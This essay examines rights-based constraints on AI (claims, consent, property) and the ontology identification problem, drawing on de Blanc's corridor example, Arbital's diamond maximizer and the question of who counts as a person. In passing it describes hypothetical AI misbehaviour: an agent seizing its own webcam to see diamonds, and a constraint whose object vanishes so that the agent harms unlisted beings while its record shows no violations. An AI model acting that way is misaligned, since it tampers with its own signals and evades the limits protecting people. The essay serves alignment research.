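# Person and Property as Rules for AI When the World Model Changes and New Kinds of Entities Appear

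## Rights, persons and property in everyday terms

A rights-based approach to AI safety would bind a powerful AI by a short set of prohibitions: do not harm persons, do not take or use what belongs to them, and do not act on them without their consent. The AI would have to pursue any goal within those limits. Much of the appeal is that any adult understands the words. But the words developed among human beings, who each have one body and own things like land and clothes. An AI may sort the world into different kinds of things, and some entities that already exist or may soon exist, such as AI agents and copied minds, are hard to class as persons, as property or as neither. The ontology identification problem is how to tie a rule to the right things in a world model whose form nobody knows in advance. The problem is easier to follow with a clear idea of what the rules mean in ordinary cases.

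### Claims, duties and constraints

The word "right" covers several different things, which lawyers used to run together. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1913) distinguished them in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*. He thought the word best fit the relation called a claim. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off, and these are two descriptions of the same fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) states generally that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. Y owes the duty to X in particular, and wrongs X by trespassing. A rule of this kind therefore requires someone to whom the duty is owed, and an AI that is to obey the rule has to identify them.

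In Hohfeld's scheme, a privilege is only the absence of a duty. The owners of a shrimp salad might tell X to eat it if he can, without agreeing to let him. X then wrongs nobody by eating the salad, but he has no complaint if someone holds on to the dish. Hohfeld also added powers, which are abilities to change who owes what to whom, and immunities, which are protections against other people's powers.

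Hohfeld also insisted on separating all these relations from the physical and mental facts that bring them about, which he called "operative facts". For a contract between A and B, they include an offer, an acceptance, a minimum age and, listed without comment, the fact that each party is a human being. Because nobody can see a duty, an AI could find out what it owes, and to whom, only by recognising the operative facts in whatever terms it models the world.

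Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) uses the example of a rampaging mob to show that it matters how a claim enters an agent's decisions. Suppose a mob, enraged by a crime, will kill three people and burn part of a town unless the official in charge punishes a man he knows is innocent. If the official's goal is to minimize rights violations, he punishes the man. Nozick called this outlook a "utilitarianism of rights" and preferred to treat rights as side constraints. On his view, the official first rules out every act by which he would himself violate someone's rights, then chooses the remaining act that best serves his goals. He therefore may not punish the innocent man, even to prevent the three deaths.

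Let V be the set of acts that violate rights, G(a) the value of an act a for the agent's goal, and N(a) the total number of violations that anyone will commit if the agent does a. The constrained agent picks the act outside V with the highest G(a), while the minimiser picks the act with the lowest N(a), even if it is in V.

These rules would lead a powerful AI to act very differently. A system that minimised violations would have a reason to take over the police, watch everyone and lock up likely offenders if this reduced violations overall. A constrained system can comply by doing nothing, at least when its duties are only to refrain from certain acts. But claims to be given things can add up to more than the available resources, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, so a system may be unable to satisfy them all. An engineer might try to imitate a constraint inside a goal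 by giving the agent's own violations an infinite negative weight. Nozick considered this and thought it gimmicky. It also requires the agent to know which acts are its own, because the goal now includes the phrase "my doing it".

Nozick accepts constraints because he thinks people are separate individuals. It makes sense to suffer at the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. But to sacrifice one man for others, he argues, is simply to use him, because the benefit goes to them and "his is the only life he has". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* judges this argument suggestive rather than compelling, and notes that Nozick left open whether constraints give way when keeping them would mean "catastrophic moral horror". The designer of an AI has to settle that question, and an exception for catastrophes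 would make the constraints depend on the AI's own forecasts again.

### Consent and ownership

Consent lifts a claim that one person holds against another. If nobody could lift a claim, surgery, sport and borrowing a friend's bicycle would all be wrongs. In Hohfeld's terms, someone who consents is using a power. A neighbour who invites a visitor in waives his claim that the visitor stay out, and the visitor gains a privilege of entering. A boxer who agrees to a match waives the claim not to be hit on the nose. The punch is physically the same whether or not he agreed, which matters for whether an AI could identify consent from a physical description of events.

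Only the holder of a claim, or someone entitled to act for the holder, can waive it, and the waiver covers only what that holder was owed. A patient's consent to an operation, for example, does not release the surgeon from a promise to someone else to be elsewhere at that time. What the holder knows also matters. Nozick thought that you still use a man as a means if he deals with you only because he doesn't know what you intend, even if you pay him enough that he is happy with the exchange.

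Ownership combines several kinds of rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), property in general is a matter of rules about access to and control of resources and other things of value. Hohfeld complained that lawyers and laymen use the word sometimes for an object and sometimes for the legal interest in it, without noticing the shift. Owning a field is a set of relations between the owner and everyone else, distinct from the field itself. In the *Rights* entry's example, the owner of a computer has a privilege of using it and a claim that others leave it alone. She also has powers to waive that claim by lending the computer, extinguish it by abandoning the computer, or transfer it by a sale or gift. And she has an immunity, because other people cannot ordinarily waive, extinguish or transfer her claim. These rights have exceptions (she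 may not use the computer to break into someone else's, and the state may take it as evidence), but their basic structure stays the same. When a rule for AI forbids taking property, "property" means a thing in which someone holds a set of rights like this.

Theorists disagree about whether property is only a set of rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute between this "bundle theory" and a rival conception, full liberal ownership, and adds that the disagreements get worse when people apply the concept of property to airwaves, information, reputations and brand names.

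Rights also differ in strength. Under what lawyers call a property rule, nobody may touch a thing without the owner's permission, whereas a liability rule lets others take it without asking if they compensate the owner for the loss. Nozick himself wavered on this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. An AI that only had to compensate owners could rearrange much of the world without their consent.

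### Hanson's case for law over values

Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* is an early statement of the case for governing AI in this way. Hanson, an economist, wrote the blog post just after a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had missed the big picture. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for people they knew and liked, a market for their skills, cheap goods, and some assurance that nobody would take their lives or livelihoods, and would hardly base the choice on a survey of the inhabitants' values.

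Hanson applied the same test to robots. While their abilities are roughly human, people should want them capable and law-abiding, since such robots make good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans are like retirees choosing a country. They have little to sell and depend on their neighbours to respect their savings. Hanson hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protected humans. In a rich enough economy, even a small "retirement income" would then buy a comfortable life.

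Hanson returned to the theme in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned of disaster from a powerful AI with the wrong value system. Hanson argued that people who look, talk and act differently already live in peace through trade, contract, law and treaties. All they need is some shared idea of what behaviour to expect from each other, and languages they can translate. He later added that he was not saying there was nothing to fear. The post mentions translation only briefly, but that condition may be the hardest to meet for an AI with an unfamiliar model of the world.

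Rules also look simpler than values and easier to check. "Do not steal" is a short sentence, but nobody has managed to write down everything that people care about. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a post written in partial agreement with Hanson, starts from the difficulty of predicting what a much more intelligent agent will do. If you don't know how the agent would act on a given set of values, you can't easily tell from its actions whether it has them. It is easier to tell whether it has kept a simple rule. The post draws a comparison with companies, where it is hard enough to find out whether a firm gave its workers proper toilet breaks, and close to hopeless to find out whether its policy on toilet breaks is the best one by society's values. The post makes an exception for an AI so powerful, so early, that nobody except its programmer has any say, because in that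 case the AI's values may matter most.

A reader commenting on Hanson's original post raises a good objection by asking why engineers who can make an AI value obedience to the law wouldn't also give it other good values. The natural reply is that obedience is a simpler goal, but this is true only if the AI already understands "person", "property" and "consent" much as people do. A good deal of the rules' simplicity comes from that shared understanding.

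*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why the strong would obey the law. It describes law as a standing commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who tries to organise a defection risks punishment, and after one successful plunder of a minority, everyone has more reason to fear being in the next minority to be plundered. Neither mechanism depends on human kindness. Both fail if one agent is stronger than all the others combined, and they weaken where an obvious line divides the potential victims from everyone else, as a line between humans and machines might. The abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), argues that law is valuable to people because they have limited memories, play favourites and find it hard to coordinate, so agents without those weaknesses have less reason to value it.

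These objections apply to relying on incentives. Designers could instead build the constraint into the AI, so that it holds even when the AI could get away with breaking it. The constraint would then depend less on the balance of power and much more on what its words mean. Among people, courts decide what counts as theft, but an AI with a built-in constraint applies its own understanding of "theft" long before any court hears of the case. *Learning societal values from law*, a later proposal, has the same problem. Humans would still write the laws, but AI would be trained to interpret them, and an unfamiliar model of the world would distort that interpretation.

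### Assumptions behind the everyday concepts

People rarely spell out what has to be true for these rules to work, because among human beings it nearly always is true.

- A person has one body and one mind. To strike the body is to harm the person, and to find the body is to find the one whose consent is needed.
- Persons come in whole numbers. Elections depend on this, and so does any tally of victims.
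- A person persists. The woman who signed the lease in March is the one who owes the rent in June, and she still owns in June what she bought in March.
- Nobody can copy a person, or merge two people into one. Nozick's argument about the only life a man has leans heavily on this.
- Everyone lives at about the same pace. Notice periods and prison sentences make sense because a month is about as long for one party as for another.
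- People can tell owned things apart. One of the judges whom Hohfeld quotes describes property as a right over "a determinate thing".
- Nothing is both a person and property. A tool, for Nozick, is something we may use in any way that serves our ends, so long as we do not wrong other people with it. A person is not like that. Slave codes denied this to millions of people, so the assumption is a moral and legal achievement and not a fact of nature.

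Some ordinary cases already strain our everyday ideas of person and property. Conjoined twins share parts of a body, and the money in a bank account isn't any particular set of coins. The law handles such cases with special rules. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023) tentatively list claims about a society in which exceptions would be routine because many of its members would be software. For example, one-person-one-vote would have to change if anyone could mass-produce minds that reliably supported a cause.

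### Ontologies and four difficult kinds of entity

An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things and relations it uses to model the world. The everyday human ontology contains people, objects, places and promises, while a physicist's might contain particles and fields. An ontology shift replaces one ontology with another. After a shift, the terms in the old rules must be redefined so that the rules apply in the new model, a process called rebinding. A goal can lose its meaning during this process.

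"Person" also has two senses that are easily confused. A moral person is a being with the moral standing that ordinary adult humans have. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties.

Some entities fit the everyday ontology badly even if the AI's own model never changes:

- **Copies** are duplicates of a mind, which anyone with access could make if the mind exists as data. When one mind becomes several that each continue it, philosophers speak of fission; when several become one, of merging.
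- **Emulations**, or uploads, are programs that reproduce the working of a particular person's brain. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful one would be conscious, and that the emulated human could survive as one.
- **Corporations** are organisations that the law treats as persons. They own property and sign contracts, and shareholders own and sell stakes in them.
- **AI agents** are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, for instance by writing software or making purchases. A company may own an agent's weights, the numbers fixed by training that make up the model, and start thousands of instances from them, each a separate running process with its own context. Whether "the agent" is then the weights, one instance or all of them together has no settled answer, and Bostrom and Shulman do not think it obvious whether present or near-term AIs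 are conscious to any degree.

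## How a goal can lose its meaning when a world model changes

After an ontology shift, a rule may no longer refer to anything in the AI's model, even though the world hasn't changed. This can happen to any goal. Researchers have mostly studied it with goals such as standing in a certain spot or making diamonds, which are far simpler than respect for persons.

### Translating a goal into a new model

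Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the problem an early mathematical form. In one of his examples, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic and may not appear in the new model. The agent then can't score the new model's states, and it can't plan until it finds a way to do so. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

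He studied this problem in very small models. Each has a finite list of states that the agent does not observe directly. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves probabilistically to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. The programmers supplied a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state of the old model, O₀. The agent now believes the new model, O₁, but U assigns no numbers to the states of O₁.

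De Blanc's remedy is a map φ that runs backwards, from the new model to the old. For each new state s, φ gives a probability to every old state o, roughly the degree to which s corresponds to o. The translated goal, U∘φ, then values s at the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o), summing over all the old states o.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states would make no difference, and he wanted two nearly identical models to get a nearly one-to-one map. So he looked for φ together with a map from old to new, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, such that each model can simulate the other. To simulate a step in the new model, the agent translates its current state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the action's effect,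 and translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction and for every action, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings.

De Blanc measures any mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when the two are identical, grows as they differ more, and becomes infinite if the approximation gives zero probability to something that the true distribution allows. He adds up the divergences over all states, actions and directions, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total. The search does not use U, so the map is the same for every goal.

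### The corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, labelled a, b, c and d from left to right. The agent can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for d and 0 elsewhere. The agent then finds out that the corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5. De Blanc thought it most plausible that the agent should still go to the right end, though it might conceivably stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected.

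His program started from random maps and kept making small changes until none improved the result. It found several solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs. In that solution, cell 1 corresponds to a, cell 2 to b, cell 4 to c and cell 5 to d. Cell 3 corresponds to b with probability 0.503 and to c with probability 0.496. Under the translated goal, cell 5 has the value 1 and every other cell has 0, as intuition suggests.

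The right end is an easy case because both corridors have one. De Blanc does not consider the goal "stand in the second cell", but his printed matrix is enough to translate it. U is now 1 for b and 0 elsewhere, so the value of each new cell is the probability that it corresponds to b. For cell 3, this gives 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 0 = 0.503.

| New cell | Corresponds to | Value for "stand at the right end" | Value for "stand in the second cell" |
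|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | b | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | b (0.503) or c (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | c | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | d | 1 | 0 |

The even split follows from the criterion. Suppose φ matched cell 3 with b alone. A step left from b leads to a, the left end, but in the new corridor a step left from cell 3 leads to cell 2. The simulation would rule out what really happens, so the error would be infinite. Matching cell 3 with c alone fails in the same way for a step right. φ therefore has to split cell 3 between b and c, and the total error from these two steps is smallest when the split is about even.

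The agent isn't uncertain about any fact, even though the figure 0.503 looks like a probability. It may know that it is in cell 3, and looking at the corridor again wouldn't tell it whether cell 3 is really the second cell of a corridor that never existed. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This overstates the recovery for cell 3, which by his own figures comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and as cell 2 or cell 4 with a probability of about 0.36 each.

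An agent that only wants to be in the second cell can simply go to cell 2, which has the full value. A prohibition is harder to translate. Under the rule "never stand in the second cell", the agent has to know whether it may enter cell 3. It could treat cell 3's score of 0.503 as a penalty, but then a large enough benefit would outweigh it, which a constraint is supposed to prevent. Or it could forbid any cell that scores above one half, which would rule out cell 3 under a ban on b but permit it under a ban on c. Both corridors look the same from either end, so that difference comes from where the computer search happened to stop.

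### The diamond maximizer

A much larger example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety and related subjects. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, attributes the entry to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The entry discusses how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is precisely defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the program may use unlimited computing power. If engineers can't specify even this goal, they probably can't specify human values.

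The entry starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that could predict its sensory inputs and rewards from its actions, and gives more weight to simpler programs that have predicted well so far. Its designers can interpret a program's output because it has the same format as the signal from the agent's camera, but they know nothing about how the program works inside. A program that predicts the camera's signal perfectly may contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but there is no general rule for finding the part that represents carbon.

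A program that predicts the signal from a camera in a room might not contain a recognisable model of the room. One of Arbital's examples is a program that simulates some other universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation in it, and gets that civilisation to predict the camera signal. To count diamonds, a utility function would have to decode that universe and then the thoughts of its inhabitants, and it would succeed only if they had worked out how much diamond there was in the outer world.

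The obvious fix is to allow only hypotheses in a known format. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and every hypothesis represents the world as a list of classical atoms. Each atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bound to it. To measure diamond, the agent counts the type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms. It can compute this count for every world it can imagine.

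The real world, however, is quantum-mechanical. Experiments begin to give results that no simple arrangement of classical atoms explains, and the agent cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow for that. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a huge computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that simulation. Arbital gives no prediction of what the agent would do in practice.

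Allowing the agent to believe in quantum physics doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. Let p be the probability it still gives to worlds with fundamental carbon atoms, and D(a) the diamond it expects in those worlds if it does a. In all other worlds the count finds no type-6 objects and returns some constant k, whatever the agent does. The expected value of a is then

(1 − p) · k + p · D(a).

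The first term is the same for every act, so only D(a) affects which act comes out best, even if p is one in a billion. The agent may be almost certain that it lives in a quantum world and still choose every action for its effect on worlds that almost certainly don't exist. That is why Arbital treats giving a class of worlds no probability as equivalent to giving them all the same utility. Either way, those worlds don't affect the agent's choices.

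### Rebinding the goal

A person who wanted diamonds would handle the discovery of nuclear physics differently. They would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and that a covalent bond is a sharing of electrons, and they would go on counting as before. Arbital calls getting an agent to do this the utility rebinding problem. De Blanc's U∘φ is a candidate formula for tiny models, so Arbital slightly overstates the difficulty when it reports that nobody has a candidate. Writing today's physics into the agent would only postpone the problem. Physicists have known about quantum fields for about a century, and something else may lie beneath them.

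Arbital outlines two ways an agent might find carbon again after each change. Both require hypotheses in a language the designers can read, such as one that describes objects and their causes. The agent could search its new model for an object made of six things of one kind, six of another and six of a third, which bonds to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. Or it could start from labelled pictures of diamonds and look for whatever causes them. Either search may return several candidates, in which case Arbital suggests that the agent ask its programmers rather than average over the answers.

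Rebinding is easier in some cases than in others. Pärnpuu argues that the ontology identification problem is a family of problems. In some, the new model is finer or coarser than the old, as when physicists replaced atoms with subatomic particles. These range from simple reductions to pairs of theories whose concepts don't correspond at all. In others, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. For example, pointing a finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. He also discusses goals that turn out to have no object, like an instruction to find someone's sister when that person has no sister.

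*How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* warns against practising on the easiest cases, such as a diamond-making agent that encounters a slightly heavier isotope of carbon for the first time. The corridor example partly supports this warning, because someone who tested de Blanc's method only on "stand at the right end" would think it worked perfectly.

### New representations of an unchanged world

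A goal can also lose its meaning even when the agent discovers nothing new about the world. No practical agent would track every atom. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would keep a map with several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane, atoms when it does chemistry and nuclei when it builds a reactor. Such an agent will keep looking for more efficient ways to store what it knows.

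Suppose the diamond maximizer starts to record each gemstone as a single entry, such as "diamond crystal, two grams", instead of a list of about 10²³ atoms. Its beliefs about the world, including its physics, haven't changed, but the function that counts type-6 objects now finds none. According to Arbital, changes like this will probably come long before any AI revises physics, so designers would meet the problem early.

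In 2016, Pärnpuu did not yet consider this a practical problem, because programmers could still adjust a system by hand. Since then, systems that learn their own representations have become common. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) describes learned world models whose internal variables people cannot interpret and which are tied to the task used in training. It proposes splitting the model's internal state so that the reward depends only on a part made of explicit symbols. The system can then take on a new goal stated in those symbols without further experience. This protects the goal while the rest of the model changes, but only if the symbols the designers chose at the start stay adequate. An agent that later needed to represent a kind of thing those symbols don't cover would have much the same problem as the classical-atom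 agent.

Arbital also criticized the lack of a formal theory of reasoning with maps at several levels. Research on causal abstraction now provides part of one. A causal model represents what would happen if someone intervened to change one of its variables. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), a coarse model is an abstraction of a detailed one if interventions have the same effects in both, once translated between the levels. Many maps between levels meet this condition poorly, so *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) measures the error by comparing the detailed model's translated predictions with the coarse model's direct predictions.

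A coarse model can also be right about one question and wrong about another. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) formalizes this. The four-cell corridor, for example, correctly predicts where an agent that starts at the left end will be after ten steps to the right, but not after three. So whether an old concept survives in a new model may depend on which questions we need it to answer to apply the rule.

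A reader commenting on the Arbital entry argues that the problem comes from using diamonds as the example. In the reader's view, the example leads people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it, which everyone agrees is a dead end. The reader argues that a system that learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same ability to work out what the word means under a new physics, but still agrees that getting an agent to pursue things in the outside world is difficult.

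The objection is a good one against hand-written definitions, and most current AI systems learn their concepts. But an agent can understand a word without having a goal that follows the word's meaning. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn what people want from examples, describes a small-scale failure of this kind. A robot that learned its reward function from demonstrations with a paintbrush may give arbitrary values to situations with modelling clay, even when the clay serves the same purpose in the task. Understanding clay better would not by itself fix the reward function.

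### Goals defined over sensory inputs

An agent could avoid translating its goal if the goal referred only to its own inputs, because its camera delivers the same kind of signal whatever the agent comes to believe about atoms. AIXI, for example, maximises the numbers that arrive on a reward channel, and de Blanc acknowledges that such an agent never has an ontological crisis.

He rejects the approach because an agent's builders want it to change the outside world. The reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal than to make the changes. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds, and can get them by building a machine that takes control of its webcam and shows it diamonds all day. A rule against theft would fail in the same way if it only required the agent to avoid receiving reports of theft.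 Rules that protect other people have to refer to those people, so the terms in the rules depend on the agent's model of the world.

### Formal work since de Blanc

De Blanc acknowledged that his method was ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same and that both models use time steps of the same length. The computation also becomes infeasible as models grow. The map for the corridor has 20 entries, but a map between two models that each describe the world by 30 yes-or-no features would have about a billion billion. De Blanc hoped that others would study how people reinterpret their own values. Pärnpuu gives the example of a Christian who loses her faith and continues to help the poor for other reasons.

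Much of the later work is about when translation is possible. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that the first agent can be sure its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever variable the second agent uses, exactly when two conditions hold. The first agent's variable must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known, and an observer must be able to work out that value from either part alone.

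Temperature in a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. If someone knows the temperature, they can learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed state of a distant one, and a measurement in either region reveals the temperature. Any rival model that explains the connection between the regions has to include the information they share, so it must contain the temperature in some form. The conditions are also necessary. A rival agent could explain the connection trivially by using the full state of one region as its hidden variable, and a concept can be recovered from that variable only if it can be read from that region alone.

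This partly answers de Blanc's worry about the agent with the temperature goal. A quantum model that predicts the gas as well as the classical one, and accounts for what the gas's regions have in common, still has a quantity that corresponds to temperature. The theorem also tolerates small errors. But it applies only where the old and new models agree in their predictions, and agents often change models because the old one predicted badly. The two corridor models, for example, predict different outcomes for taking three steps to the right. Some parts of the world also have no variable that meets both conditions. Where one exists, the agents still have to find out which word or variable refers to it.

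Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts leads to a similar result in a different way. The review *Condensation* explains the theory by comparing a set of concepts to notebooks behind an information desk. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant label. To keep the piles small, material that several answers share should go in a notebook of its own. Eisenstat proved that if two nearly efficient ways of organising the same information serve the same questions, their concepts approximately match, so their users could translate between them.

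Both theories, like de Blanc's, leave the goal out of the translation. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) instead simplifies a model by starting from a property that the user wants to check and merging the states that satisfy or violate it for the same reasons. This seems better for a prohibition, because it preserves the distinctions that the rule depends on. But someone must still state the property in terms of the detailed model, and a rule written for the old model doesn't do that.

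The most radical alternative, in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, is an agent that considers many theories of physics, each with its own kinds of physical state, so a goal has no single list of states to refer to. One could require every theory to come with a map from its states to a fixed set of valued things, such as paperclips. Kosoy and Appel reject this because a false theory could then tie the laws of physics to those things with little added complexity. For example, a constant of nature could double if all the paperclips are red. In an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave the parallel example of an agent that thinks in terms of its camera image and might seriously consider that physics changes whenever someone throws a towel over the camera.

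*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* attaches value to computations instead. The agent asks which computations the physical world carries out, a question that makes sense under any of the agent's theories. For a diamond maximizer, the relevant computations would be simulations of the physics that defines diamond. This approach restricts what the agent can value. A later review, posted with the paper, traces the strongest objection to a "monotonicity principle". Roughly, such an agent can never count the running of an additional computation as a loss. That fits badly with a rule against harm, under which certain events should not happen.

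Other researchers ask what an agent should do with a state that has no counterpart in its old model. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) discusses reverse Bayesianism, a rule for beliefs under which the relative likelihoods of the old kinds of object stay the same when an agent becomes aware of a new kind. *Extension & Universality* (2015) suggests a similar rule for values, under which a value function extends to the new parts of an ontology and keeps its old values on the old parts. Neither rule determines how much value the agent should assign to the new kind of object.

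Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, describe an agent that can reach states it did not know existed. It starts by giving each new state the average of its estimates for the states it knows. They prove that the agent still learns to act well at close to the best known rates, if new states are usually no better than the average known one. A similar average over the old corridor would value cell 3 at 0.25 for the goal "stand in the second cell", where de Blanc's map gives about 0.5. The proof requires the starting value to be at least as high as the state's true value, and anything below the average may fall short. If the starting value is too high, the agent can correct it from the rewards it later receives. An agent that must obey a prohibition gets no such correction unless someone tells it that it has broken the rule, and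 by then the harm may be done.

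## Why redefining "person" decides moral questions

An agent that can no longer recognise diamonds makes fewer diamonds. If it can no longer recognise persons, the loss falls on whoever the rule was protecting, and anyone who supplies a new definition is choosing whom to protect. That choice is a moral one, even if the engineer who makes it only wants the software to run again. The argument for this has five steps:

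1. A rights constraint covers every person, so an agent that obeys it must be able to tell which things are persons.
2. "Person" is a basic term in the everyday model. In a finer model, built from particles, cells or computations, it isn't basic, and somebody has to define it.
3. The finer model contains cases that users of the everyday term never had to sort.
4. Any definition precise enough for a program to apply will sort those cases anyway.
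5. Whether such a case belongs among the persons is a moral question, which the facts in the new model don't settle by themselves.

### The coin-collecting robot

The computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated the importance of basic terms with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects that obey something like high-school physics, plus people and pets with a simple psychology. A prankster replaces this model with modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so the robot crashes when the new model supplies particles instead.

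Wei Dai thinks human values have a similar structure. Our values seem to apply to our models of the world, which divide it cleanly into self, other people and "dumb matter", even though the world itself isn't divided that cleanly. In everyday thinking, pain is something like a tag attached to a person, but physics contains no such tags.

A side constraint forbids the agent itself to harm other people, so it uses two of these categories. A human can be selfish by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. Wei Dai points out that an AI that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself to be selfish. It would need the same description to obey a side constraint.

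### Chimpanzees and carbon-14

Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer has to make a small decision of this kind when it learns about neutrons. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two extra neutrons, which make it heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. It counts as carbon if the agent redefines carbon as "a nucleus with six protons", but not if the definition also requires six neutrons. The two definitions agree about almost 99% of natural carbon, so an engineer who tried both on ordinary diamonds might not notice the difference.

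Yudkowsky compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they understand that minds have parts, they have to decide how to value a being with only some of those parts. A chimpanzee's brain has much the same layout as a human one, but a smaller frontal cortex. Chimpanzees can reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but don't have recursive language, in which phrases nest inside other phrases. Even people who agreed on all of this could disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. An engineer who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities answers this moral question by choosing which ones to require.

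The designer of a diamond maximizer is free to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because the decision makes no difference to the atom. Leaving a chimpanzee out of the definition of "person" can cause it to suffer, so the two cases differ in this respect, although Yudkowsky calls them exactly analogous.

A program that tests whether something is a person returns an answer for every input, including cases that people could leave open for centuries. It therefore has to classify apes even if the finer model adds no new moral question about them, since people argued about apes long before anyone compared their brains with ours.

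A moral ruling can look like a metaphysical claim. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks who "we" are when philosophers warn that AI may destroy us. According to animalism, each of us is a living organism, so a non-biological AI can't be one of us. If we are instead minds, and a mind needs only the right organisation, some AIs could be one of us. Suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people survive only by replacing everything except their upper brains with machinery. An animalist has to call that extinction, though many people who worry about extinction probably wouldn't. Sauchelli adds that an AI might deserve moral recognition without being one of us. So even a perfect definition of "human being" wouldn't tell an engineer who has rights.

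### How a constraint fails silently

A constraint can also fail in a way that is harder to notice than the failure of a goal. Suppose an act is permitted only if it harms no person. Let P be the set of things in the agent's model that count as persons, and A(P) the set of acts that pass this test.

If P is empty, "x is a person" is false for every x. Logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first half is false, which they call vacuous truth, so every act passes. Each new member of P adds a condition and removes none, so A(P) shrinks or stays the same.

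Suppose an AI has to clear a building site as cheaply as possible, and people are asleep in the building. What it may do depends on what counts as a person:

| What satisfies "person" | Demolish now | Wake everyone, then demolish | Leave the building alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every human being | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Nothing | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Every living cell | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

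If nothing meets the definition of "person", the AI demolishes the building at once, because that is cheapest. If nearly everything in the model meets it, the rule permits no act, except perhaps doing nothing. Even doing nothing may break the rule if the model consists of particles, because the AI moves electrons and warms the air just by thinking about what to do.

When a goal loses its object, the agent has nothing to aim at, so the owner of the coin-collecting robot will soon find it standing still. If a constraint loses its object instead, the agent keeps pursuing its goal without that limit. A program that searches its model for persons and finds none needn't crash, because an empty list is a valid result. The agent can then honestly say it has harmed no person, and its record will show no violations, just like the record of an agent that has behaved perfectly.

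Partial failures are more likely than a completely empty P. If a definition leaves out one kind of being, the rule doesn't limit what the agent does to those beings, and nothing draws attention to the gap. Definitions that are too broad are easier to notice. An AI that refuses to mow the lawn because it classifies grass as persons will soon annoy its owner. But if the AI wrongly leaves out emulations, the emulations have the most reason to complain, and it may not count their complaints. Ordinary testing will therefore tend to correct overly broad definitions sooner than overly narrow ones.

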